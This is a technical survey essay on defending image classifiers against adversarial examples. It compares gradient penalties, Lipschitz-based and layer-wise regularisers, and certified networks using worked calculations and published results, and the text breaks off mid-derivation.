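# Approximate regularisation as a defence against adversarial examples, and the case for penalising input gradients

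## What should a robust network minimise, and why is that objective approximated?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning model get it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that give each picture one label from a fixed list. Szegedy and colleagues described the problem in deep neural networks in 2013. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixels of a panda photograph by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. The result looked the same to a person, but a leading network of the time labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

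Defenders can try to remove this weakness during training, which adjusts a network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label. In these defences, a regulariser is an extra term in the loss that grows when small changes to the input could do damage. Ideally, a defender would minimise the worst loss that any allowed change could produce. That quantity is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so regularisers use an easier approximation, and the defence depends heavily on how close that approximation is.

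### Budgets, accuracy and attacks

A defender has to state how large a change the network should withstand. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it depends on a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change. *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) lists three norms in common use. The L0 norm counts the altered pixels. The L2 norm is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels each change a little. The L∞ or maximum norm is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

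Budgets can also be unreasonably large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that when pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may shift each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey square. They were responding to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. No classifier can reach that accuracy at that budget against a competent attacker, so the attack must have been weak.

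Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the network labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack has modified them within a stated budget. Robust accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the network, and almost any network appears robust against a weak attack.

Attackers also differ in what they know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute any gradient. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds adversarial examples on another network and tries them on the target. This often works, a property that *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) calls transferability.

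Most white-box attacks rely on the input gradient, which is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input and not, as in ordinary training, with respect to the weights. It gives, for every pixel, the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel's value rises. Roughly from weakest to strongest, the attacks that matter here are these:

- The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step. It adds ε to every pixel with a positive gradient and subtracts ε from every pixel with a negative one.
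- DeepFool looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whatever its size. It treats the classifier as linear, jumps to the nearest decision boundary of that linear version, and repeats until the label flips. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, got perturbations about a fifth the size of FGSM's this way, though they give no guarantee of finding the smallest.
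- Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small signed steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each step moves the image back inside the budget if it has strayed out.
- Carlini and Wagner's attacks, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), lower a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a term that rewards a changed label. The L2 version computes that term from the logits, the raw scores that the network later converts into probabilities. According to *Feature Squeezing* (2017), this choice is what gets the attack past defensive distillation, a well-known early defence.
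- AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs a fixed set of strong attacks, one of which needs no gradients. The motive, according to *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression* (2021), is that a network with obscured gradients can stop PGD.

The order is only rough. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour pictures in ten classes. They used adversarial training, in which an attack (here PGD) modifies the inputs during training. They then attacked the network with a maximum-norm budget of 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

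| Attack on the CIFAR-10 network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.3% |
| FGSM, white-box | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, white-box | 50.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps, white-box | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps, white-box | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from an independently trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps, transferred from a copy with ordinary training | 86.0% |

The network classifies fewer than half its inputs correctly under 20 steps of PGD, but someone who ran only the last test would have reported 86% robust accuracy. The attack in the Carlini-Wagner row is a point weaker than the best PGD attack, but Mądry and colleagues used only the loss function from Carlini and Wagner's attack and optimised it with PGD, so the comparison is weak evidence about the original.

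### The min-max objective and its inner maximum

Once the budget is fixed, the thing to minimise is easy to write down. Mądry and colleagues put it as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for an input, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the worst-case loss, which is the highest loss that any perturbation within the budget can reach. The attacker tries to find this maximum, while the defender solves the outer minimisation by choosing weights that keep it small. Mądry and colleagues trace this form to Abraham Wald's work in statistics around 1940. It is attractive because it provides a guarantee. If the worst-case loss at an input is low enough, no attack within the budget succeeds there, including attacks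 that nobody has invented yet.

The guarantee holds only if the inner maximum can be found, and a deep network's loss has many separate peaks inside the budget. A gradient method climbs one of them without showing whether another is higher. The problem is hard for other methods too. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (2017) proves in an appendix that finding the worst perturbation in a box is NP-hard for networks of ReLUs, the standard units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. NP-hardness means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and few computer scientists expect one to be found.

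Maximising a ReLU network's output exactly is hard because such networks can encode logic puzzles. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) starts with a list of clauses, each of the form "this variable is true or that one is false or a third is true", and builds a network with one hidden layer and four ReLUs per clause. The network's highest output, over all inputs between 0 and 1, equals one third of the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once. Finding this maximum therefore solves the puzzle, which is a classic hard problem. Soltanalian also proves that adding a little random noise to the weights does not remove the difficulty. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no exact method runs in polynomial expected time on every network perturbed this way.

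Training is harder still, at least in theory, because the defender must find weights for which no bad perturbation exists. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example near a given input is NP-complete. They also prove that finding weights that make the classifier robust, even at one input, is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, which means it may stay hard even with a machine that instantly solves any NP problem. They suggest that this gap in difficulty helps explain why attackers have broken so many defences.

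These are all worst-case results, so they are limited evidence about networks used in practice. Soltanalian expressly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard cases, and Marro and Lombardi concede that robustness may be computationally tractable in particular circumstances. The practical evidence is more encouraging. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The local maxima it reached were far apart, but their loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. They admit that an isolated maximum with a much higher loss could still exist. On networks small enough to compute exact answers, Marro and Lombardi found that a pool of seven ordinary attacks overestimated the true distance to the decision boundary by between 2% and 5% on average.

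A long search usually comes close to the worst-case loss, at least on the networks where this has been possible to check. The result is still only a lower bound, since a better attack may find a higher loss. Mądry and colleagues used 7 PGD steps per training input on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update. People have looked for a formula that would replace the search with a single calculation as much because of this added computation as because of the theorems.

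### The first-order estimate

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, supply such a formula. They start from the same min-max problem and remark that an exact solution is not easy even for linear regression, where the inner problem already asks for the maximum of a convex function. They then pretend that the loss is linear around the input. Write g for the input gradient. For a small perturbation,

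$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + g\cdot\delta$$

and the attacker now only has to make g·δ as large as possible. Lyu and colleagues do this with Lagrange multipliers, but Hölder's inequality gets there faster. If the budget limits the Lp norm of δ, the inequality gives

$$g\cdot\delta \;\le\; \|g\|_{p^*}\,\|\delta\|_p \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_{p^*}, \qquad \frac1p+\frac1{p^*}=1$$

The norm with exponent p* is the dual of the one that limits the attacker. The attacker can reach the bound exactly, by choosing each coordinate of the perturbation as

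$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\left(\frac{|g_i|}{\|g\|_{p^*}}\right)^{1/(p-1)}$$

so the worst-case loss comes to approximately

$$L(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x L\|_{p^*}$$

This first-order estimate turns the min-max problem into ordinary minimisation of the loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. The budget sets the strength of the penalty.

The norm in the penalty depends on the norm that limits the attacker. Under a maximum-norm limit (p = ∞), the exponent in the formula for δ becomes zero, so every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. This perturbation is FGSM, and the penalty is ε times the L1 norm of the gradient, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Under an L2 limit, the attacker moves along the gradient, and the penalty is ε times the gradient's L2 norm. Under an L1 limit, which restricts the total change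 over all pixels, the attacker changes only the pixel with the steepest gradient, and the penalty is ε times the largest absolute value among the gradient's entries.

Lyu and colleagues prefer the L2 version, partly because they find it unnatural that the L1 penalty treats directions in the input space unequally. That is a reasonable argument about generalisation, but the L1 norm follows from the derivation when the attacker has a maximum-norm budget.

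Logistic regression gives a clean test of the estimate's accuracy because the exact answer is available. Suppose a classifier has two inputs and weights (3, −4), and its margin is 2 on an example with correct label +1. The margin is the classifier's score multiplied by the label, so it is positive when the classifier is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)), or 0.127 at a margin of 2.

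We need the input gradient for the estimate. The loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e²) = 0.119 as the margin grows, so the gradient is −0.119 times the weights, or (−0.358, 0.477). Its L1 norm is 0.119 × 7 = 0.834, so the first-order estimate under a maximum-norm budget of ε is 0.127 + 0.834ε.

Goodfellow and colleagues observe that FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation for logistic regression. In this example, it lowers the first input by ε and raises the second by ε, which reduces the margin by 3ε + 4ε = 7ε. The exact worst-case loss is therefore log(1 + e^(−(2 − 7ε))).

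| Budget ε | Margin left after the attack | First-order estimate | True worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.210 | 0.241 |
| 0.286 | 0.0 | 0.365 | 0.693 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.544 | 1.701 |

At a budget of 0.1, the estimate is slightly too low. At 0.5, it is less than a third of the true value and, worse, wrongly implies that the classifier still gets this example right. The estimated loss is 0.544, below the 0.693 that an example exactly on the decision boundary would incur, but the attacker had already crossed the boundary at a budget of 0.286.

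The error comes from curvature, which is how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves. The linear formula treats the gradient as constant. In the example, the gradient grows as the attacker pushes the margin down, so the loss rises at an increasing rate. When the budget rises fivefold, from 0.1 to 0.5, the error rises nearly fortyfold, from 0.031 to 1.157. The estimate here can only be too low because the logistic loss curves upwards everywhere. A deep network's loss curves upwards in some places and downwards in others, so the estimate can be too low or too high.

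At every budget in the table, FGSM pointed exactly at the worst perturbation, and the linear formula was wrong only about the resulting loss. A defender who measures the loss at the FGSM point gets 1.701, while one who adds the gradient penalty gets 0.544. Lyu and colleagues train on the shifted input, although they present the method as a penalty. The two procedures agree for a tiny budget. In a deep network, where the gradient changes direction as the input moves, even the FGSM direction may be wrong.

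Real images have many more than two inputs, which increases the penalty. Goodfellow and colleagues note that if a linear model has n inputs and weights of average size m, a maximum-norm attacker can shift its score by εmn, so hundreds of changes, each too small to notice, add up to a large change in the output. Their logistic regression for telling handwritten 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on clean digits and 99% under FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

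### Three ways to replace the worst case

The first-order estimate is one of several substitutes researchers have used for the inner maximum. *Deep Defense* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2018) reviews others, and it helps to identify the quantity each one reduces.

In 2014, Gu and Rigazio proposed a layer-wise penalty on the Jacobian of each layer, the matrix of derivatives of that layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. They reasoned that if no single layer magnifies a change very much, the whole network will not either. The penalty does not account for whether a change magnified by one layer is then reduced by later layers.

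Other methods lower an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, using the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest factor by which a function can magnify a change in its input. If the loss has Lipschitz constant K in the attacker's norm, the worst-case loss cannot exceed L(x) + Kε. Cisse and colleagues' Parseval training and Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz regularisation both take this approach. However, *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating K within any fixed factor is NP-hard for three-layer ReLU networks. Parseval training therefore constrains each weight matrix separately, but the product of the layers' bounds can be far above the true K.

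In the logistic example K is known exactly and equals 7, since the loss never changes faster than the margin does. The bound is then 0.827 at a budget of 0.1 and 3.627 at 0.5, while the true worst-case losses are 0.241 and 1.701. The bound holds, but it is much too high for an example that the classifier already gets right with some confidence, because K is the steepest slope anywhere rather than the slope near this input.

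A local linear estimate, like the one Lyu and colleagues derived, uses the slope at the input. It is specific to each example and to the loss, and it requires one extra gradient computation. It offers no guarantee, since 0.210 and 0.544 are both underestimates.

Yan and colleagues write that regularising the objective approximately may lead to "degraded prediction accuracy on the benign test sets or unsatisfactory robustness" to advanced adversarial examples. "Benign" means unmodified, so the two concerns are lower clean accuracy and inadequate robust accuracy under strong attacks. They don't specify which methods they mean, but their review singles out the layer-wise Jacobian penalty and the two Lipschitz methods as weak against very strong attacks. They present the claim as motivation for their own method, which works directly on the adversarial perturbation, rather than as a result.

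The logistic numbers suggest how each half of the claim could come true. A substitute that overstates the worst-case loss can lower clean accuracy by training the network against damage that no attacker within the budget could do. One that understates it can let training stop too early, when a stronger attack could still find harmful perturbations within the budget. Neither outcome is inevitable, since a loose bound can still push the weights in a useful direction, and a larger ε might correct an estimate that is too low by a constant factor. Only experiments on trained networks can settle how often each outcome occurs.

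## Why can layer-by-layer approximations cost test accuracy?

A layer-by-layer penalty ignores how later layers can shrink changes passed on by earlier ones, so it can be high for a network that is insensitive as a whole. Training then moves away from that network, even if it classifies well and no small change to the input could make it misclassify.

### The Deep Contractive Network

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, began by trying to clean adversarial images before they reached the classifier. They trained an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce an image, to turn adversarial handwritten digits back into the originals. It repaired at least 90% of the errors. However, an attacker can treat the autoencoder and classifier as one longer network, and this combined network was easier to fool than the classifier alone.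 For a convolutional network, the distortion (mean squared change per pixel) that an attacker needed fell from 0.095 to 0.038. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the whole network had to be trained for robustness.

They wanted to penalise the Jacobian of the whole network:

$$L(x) + \lambda\left\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right\|_F$$

Here f is the network's output and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If it is small, every output changes slowly in every direction, at least close to x. Gu and Rigazio judged this penalty too expensive to compute with standard backpropagation, so they used a sum over layers:

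$$L(x) + \sum_{j}\lambda_j\left\|\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}\right\|_F$$

where h_j is the output of layer j and h_0 is the input. Each term needs only one layer's weights and activations. They called the result a Deep Contractive Network. They admit that minimising the sum need not minimise the original penalty, and that it "limits the capacity of the neural network", which means the range of functions the network can learn.

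Two linear layers are enough to show the mismatch. Suppose the first layer's Jacobian is diag(10, 0.1) and the second's is diag(0.1, 10). Their product is the identity, so the network returns its input unchanged, and the end-to-end Frobenius norm is √2, or 1.41. Each layer's Jacobian has a norm of 10.0, so the layer-wise sum is 20.0.

This mismatch need not reduce accuracy, because training could replace both layers with the identity, which computes the same function with a sum of 2.83. The problem arises between networks that compute different functions. For example, a network that multiplies its first input by 1.41 and ignores its second also has an end-to-end norm of 1.41, so the penalty that Gu and Rigazio wanted would be the same for it and the identity. But the smallest sum for a pair of linear layers that computes it is only 2.38, so the layer-wise penalty favours the network that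 ignores an input. For two linear layers, the smallest possible sum is twice the square root of the product's nuclear norm (the sum of its singular values). At a given end-to-end Frobenius norm, this is larger for networks that preserve more independent directions of the input. The layer-wise penalty therefore favours networks that preserve fewer directions, and accuracy suffers if the lost ones help to tell the classes apart.

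On MNIST, the test error rose for three of the four networks that Gu and Rigazio tried.

| Network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, contractive | Distortion, ordinary | Distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 (two hidden layers of 100 units) | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| N200-200-10 (two hidden layers of 200 units) | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| AE400-10 (built on an autoencoder) | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
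| ConvNet (convolutional) | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

On 10,000 test digits, the smallest network made about 230 mistakes instead of 180, and the attacker needed 27% more distortion to fool it. The trade-off was worse for the ConvNet, which made a third more mistakes and took only 12% more distortion to fool.

The attack succeeded on every example, with or without the penalty. It had no limit on distortion, and Gu and Rigazio had tuned it to fool a network at least 99% of the time with as little distortion as possible. Robustness here can therefore be judged only by how much distortion the attack needed.

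It is less clear that the layer-wise form caused the extra errors. Any penalty competes with the classification loss, and Gu and Rigazio never trained a network with the end-to-end penalty for comparison, leaving that to further study. Their paper does allow an indirect comparison, because training on inputs with added Gaussian noise becomes equivalent to using the end-to-end penalty as the noise shrinks to zero. N200-200-10 started with an error of 1.6% and a distortion of 0.087. Input noise raised these to 1.8% and 0.095, while the layer-wise penalty raised them to 2.0% and 0.102, so both methods increased distortion by roughly the same amount per extra error. These results don't suggest that the layer-wise penalty had the worse trade-off, but they are weak evidence because the noise was not especially small.

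### Parseval networks and the product of the layers

*Parseval Networks* (Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2017) splits the K in the Lipschitz bound L(x) + Kε into one factor for the loss and one for the network. The factor for the usual log loss is at most √2 under an L2 budget. For a plain feed-forward network, the factor is at most the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants. A linear layer's constant is its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product can grow exponentially with depth. If each of 28 layers has a constant of 1.5, the product is about 85,000.

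Parseval training is designed to keep the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer at 1 or below. It keeps the rows of each weight matrix at unit length and perpendicular to each other, so that the matrix cannot stretch its input. It also uses a weighted average of layer outputs where a residual network would add them. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits the last layer.

To keep the weights exactly orthogonal, one would have to solve a second optimisation problem after every training update. Cisse and colleagues take a single step towards its solution instead:

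$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^{\top} W$$

This correction changes each singular value s of the matrix to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.0003, which they used on CIFAR-10, a singular value of 2 becomes 1.998, so the correction takes thousands of updates to have much effect. They save more time in large fully connected layers by correcting only a random 30% of the rows.

These shortcuts seem harmless, since the singular values in the trained network cluster tightly around 1. Batch normalisation may matter more. This standard layer divides each feature by its spread over a batch of examples, so it magnifies any feature whose spread is below 1. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) observes that the Parseval method does not account for these layers and so does not seem to enforce its constraint strictly.

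Even exact constraints would leave the product loose. A small network can compute the absolute value of a number as

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A two-layer ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second adds the two results. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2 and the ReLUs have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the product bound on the network's Lipschitz constant is 2. The true constant is 1, because |x| never changes faster than x does. The bound is too high because the second layer stretches most when both of its inputs rise together, which the first layer and the ReLUs never allow. Ten copies of this network in a row still compute |x|, but the bound for them is 1,024.

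If a defender limits each layer's constant to 1, both layers must shrink by a factor of √2, and the network computes |x|/2, even though the original function was already within the limit. Ten copies in sequence compute only |x|/1,024. Smaller outputs narrow the gaps between the classes' scores, which raises the loss on ordinary inputs and can reduce accuracy, unless training finds another way to build the function. A larger last layer can restore the scale, but it raises the network's overall constant by the same factor.

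### Clean accuracy under Parseval training

Cisse and colleagues found hardly any such loss. Their Parseval networks raised clean accuracy from 95.63% to 96.28% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.70% to 80.72% on CIFAR-100, a similar image set with a hundred classes. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 98.38% to 98.13%, although they write that Parseval networks beat ordinary ones on clean examples from every dataset. The networks were also somewhat more robust, though the researchers tested only one attack, FGSM. At a moderate noise level, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.76%, compared with 76.62% for the ordinary network.

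Yan and colleagues got mixed results when they applied Parseval training to two other CIFAR-10 networks, a plain convolutional one and a stronger design called NIN.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ConvNet, ordinary | ConvNet, Parseval | NIN, ordinary | NIN, Parseval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.74% | 80.48% | 89.64% | 88.20% |
| FGSM, 0.2 of the reference budget | 61.62% | 69.19% | 75.61% | 75.39% |
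| FGSM, 0.5 of the reference budget | 37.84% | 50.43% | 49.22% | 49.75% |
| FGSM, full reference budget | 23.85% | 22.13% | 33.56% | 17.74% |

The reference budget is the smallest at which FGSM fools Yan and colleagues' own defended network on half of the test images. For the ConvNet, Parseval training helped at the two smaller budgets and did not lower accuracy on clean images. For NIN, it lowered clean accuracy by 1.44 points, barely changed the results at the two smaller budgets, and nearly halved accuracy at the full budget. Similarly, Parseval training increased the relative size of the perturbation DeepFool needed by 32% for the ConvNet and by 3% for NIN.

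In these experiments, the NIN results best support Yan and colleagues' claim that approximate methods can lose clean accuracy or robustness, since NIN lost both, but they cover only one network. With 10,000 test images, the choice of images alone could account for most of the ConvNet's 0.74-point gain, though NIN's loss is harder to explain that way. The table doesn't show how much either figure would vary if the training were repeated. On MNIST, clean accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points.

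Yan and colleagues also applied the method at a different stage from its inventors. They fine-tuned networks that were already trained, whereas Cisse and colleagues used it from the start of training. A network that learned without orthogonal weights may lose accuracy when a defender imposes them later. Yan and colleagues did search for a good value of β, but they were comparing the method with their own, so they had less reason to look for the conditions under which it works best.

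### Cross-Lipschitz regularisation

A penalty can avoid the product by constraining the whole network's behaviour near each example. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, argue for this local approach. An ideal robust classifier would be almost constant over large regions and change sharply between them. Its global Lipschitz constant would reflect only those sharp transitions, even if they were far from every example.

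Their guarantee uses the gap between the score of the predicted class, f_c, and the score of each other class, f_j. No perturbation δ can change the prediction if

$$\|\delta\|_p \le \min\left\{R,\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{f_c(x)-f_j(x)}{\displaystyle\max_{\|z-x\|_p\le R}\|\nabla f_c(z)-\nabla f_j(z)\|_{p^*}}\right\}$$

The numerator is the predicted class's lead, and the denominator is the fastest rate at which an attacker could close that lead anywhere within a distance R. One may choose the R that gives the best result. Only differences between gradients matter, because a change that raises all the scores equally does not change the prediction. A penalty on each score's own gradient would discourage these harmless changes too.

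The maximum in the denominator is again too hard to compute for a deep network. Hein and Andriushchenko bound it for networks with one hidden layer and report that the computation grows rapidly with more layers. For these small networks, their local guarantee was up to eight times larger than one based on the global product bound. They conclude that global constants will be too coarse to be useful for deep networks.

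For training, they replace the maximum with its value at the centre of the region:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{nC^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{l,m=1}^{C}\|\nabla f_l(x_i)-\nabla f_m(x_i)\|_2^2$$

where n is the number of training examples and C is the number of classes. This cross-Lipschitz penalty takes in the whole network at once, so it avoids the mismatch between layers. But it has the same blind spot as the first-order estimate, since the gradients may be small at every training point and grow large a short distance away. A low penalty therefore guarantees nothing by itself.

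On MNIST, the penalty improved robustness, and test error stayed about the same or fell. Results for the small networks on CIFAR-10 were mixed. On German traffic signs, dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, gave significantly better clean accuracy.

Hein and Andriushchenko also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. To fool it, their attack needed perturbations two to three times larger than for networks trained with weight decay or dropout. Test performance was slightly worse, and training took ten times as long. They could not guarantee this network's robustness and could only report the size of the perturbations their attack found. The network lost accuracy even though no layer-by-layer approximation was involved, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from making the function flatter, however flatness is measured.

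### What a guarantee costs

Defenders of Lipschitz bounds have a good reply to the complaint that they overstate the danger. An overestimate can prove that an example is safe, and an underestimate never can. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that adversarial training, which minimises only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, offers no such proof. A network with a known Lipschitz constant K gives a certificate, a distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Under an L2 budget, that distance is

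$$\frac{\text{highest score} - \text{second-highest score}}{\sqrt{2}\,K}$$

Both scores come from a single run of the network. If K is 1 and the gap between the scores is 0.4, the certified distance is 0.283, or just over 72/255. If we used an upper bound of 1,024 instead of the network's true constant, the certified distance would be 0.0003, which is still valid but too small to be useful. Brau and colleagues accordingly call the product of layer constants "overly pessimistic" as an estimate for ordinarily trained networks.

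Their preferred solution is to build networks for which the product of the layers' constants is close to the network's true constant. Orthogonal weight matrices preserve the length of every vector, so no layer stretches a change that a later layer then shrinks. A network is "1-Lipschitz" if its overall constant is at most 1. The remaining difficulty is fitting the data under this restriction.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) prove in *LipNeXt* that a convolution on a single channel, with circular padding at the image's edges, preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter can shift the image or flip its sign, but cannot blur it or detect an edge. They therefore use shifts and orthogonal matrices instead of convolutions to mix neighbouring parts of the image. They also replace the ReLU with a variant of the absolute value. The absolute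 value is then a single operation with a constant of 1, which avoids the factor of 2 in the earlier example.

Certified accuracy, the usual measure for these networks, is the share of test images that the network labels correctly with a certificate covering the whole budget. Hu and colleagues list results for earlier 1-Lipschitz networks, including AOL (2022) and BRONet (2025). Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

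| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy | Certified, L2 budget 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet, Tiny-ImageNet | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |

The 49.0% is a guaranteed minimum against any attack within the budget, while the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured under PGD is an upper bound that a better attack might lower. The budgets are very different, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who changes each by 8/255 can produce a perturbation with an L2 length of 1.74, about four times the largest budget in the table.

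Networks with this guarantee also have much lower clean accuracy. AOL's 71.6% is 24 points below the accuracy of the ordinary network that Cisse and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, although the two networks differ in more than their Lipschitz constants. Hu and colleagues write that 1-Lipschitz networks often underfit even a small dataset such as CIFAR-100, meaning that they fail to fit the training data. This would be expected if the constraint removes functions that the task needs.

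Some of this loss may be avoidable. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had 32 million parameters or fewer and gained little from being made larger. Hu and colleagues scaled theirs to between one and two billion parameters and report that accuracy was still improving with size. They claim the best clean and certified accuracy so far on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, and an improvement of up to 8% in certified accuracy on the much larger ImageNet at an L2 budget of 1. If that holds up, at least part of the accuracy gap came from the designs and sizes people had tried. These results don't help someone who adds a layer-wise penalty to an ordinary network, which has neither the orthogonal layers nor the certificate.

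### Aligning gradients layer by layer

Researchers are still proposing layer-wise regularisers without guarantees. One example is in *DeepDefense* by Lin, Yeap and Kiringa (2025), which is unrelated to Yan and colleagues' similarly named *Deep Defense*. At each chosen layer, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's features. The penalty is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between this gradient and the features, so it is zero when the two point the same way.

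If the input gradient is parallel to the input, a small perturbation at right angles to the input does not change the loss, to first order. Lin and colleagues expect most harmful perturbations to lie in those directions. They regard changes parallel to the input as mostly harmless because they only strengthen or weaken existing features.

The first-order estimate gives a reason to doubt that turning the gradient towards the input protects the network. Under an L2 budget of ε, it puts the increase in loss at ε times the length of the input gradient, whatever the gradient's direction. Turning the gradient leaves its length unchanged, and the attacker can follow it in the new direction. The alignment also weakens on new images, with the average cosine at the first layer falling from about 0.94 on the training images to 0.54 on the test images. At a cosine of 0.54, the component of the gradient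 at right angles to the features still has 84% of the gradient's length.

Lin and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 against fifteen attacks, more than most papers use. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically, and targeted APGD alters each image to make the model predict a particular wrong label. Square is a random search that uses no gradients.

| Attack | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, PGD adversarial training | Accuracy, gradient alignment |
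|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8.28% | 24.62% | 74.57% |
| APGD | 0.12% | 42.52% | 57.82% |
| Targeted APGD | 0.00% | 28.04% | 19.35% |
| Square | 8.13% | 27.90% | 57.25% |
| AutoAttack | 86.34% | 87.53% | 86.54% |

Gradient alignment does worse than adversarial training under targeted APGD, though it looks three times as good under PGD. An attacker can choose the attack, so the lowest accuracy over all fifteen attacks is what counts. This is 19.35% for gradient alignment, under targeted APGD, and 21.63% for adversarial training, under another gradient attack. Five repetitions of the targeted attack gave a standard deviation of about 7 points for gradient alignment, so there is no good evidence that either method is better by this measure.

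A fall from 74.57% to 19.35% between two gradient-based attacks is a common sign of gradient masking, where the gradients don't lead an attack to damaging perturbations that exist. The result for Square is evidence against masking, because Square doesn't use gradients and so masking can't hinder it. Lin and colleagues think the method probably gives little protection against gradient-free attacks, since all their networks were similarly vulnerable to one that changes a single pixel.

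The AutoAttack row cannot be right if AutoAttack had the same budget as APGD. AutoAttack includes a version of APGD, so it should reduce accuracy at least as much as APGD alone. Yet the undefended network's accuracy was 86.34% under AutoAttack and 0.12% under APGD. The most likely explanation is that AutoAttack was run with a much smaller budget or configured incorrectly. The table gives no budgets, and Lin and colleagues say only that each attack used identical settings for all the networks.

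They also attacked only test images that every network had already classified correctly. This makes the attacks easier to compare, but it removes any loss of clean accuracy from the results. They mention "a slight drop in accuracy" without giving its size, and attribute it mainly to the small training set.

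## Why do networks trained on one-step attacks fail against stronger ones?

Single-step adversarial training takes the worst perturbation from Lyu and colleagues' linear model but not the model's estimate of the loss. At each update, the defender moves every training image to its FGSM point and lowers the actual loss there:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(\theta,\; x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L),\; y\big)\Big]$$

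Training on one-step FGSM attacks needs one extra gradient computation per update, so an epoch (one pass through the training data) takes about as much computation as two ordinary ones. With seven PGD steps, an epoch takes about as much as eight. For years one-step training had a poor reputation, because networks trained this way resisted FGSM and little else.

### A perfect training loss without robustness

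Deep networks allow a failure that logistic regression does not. Suppose that, on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version, the loss is

$$L(t) = 4t(1-t)$$

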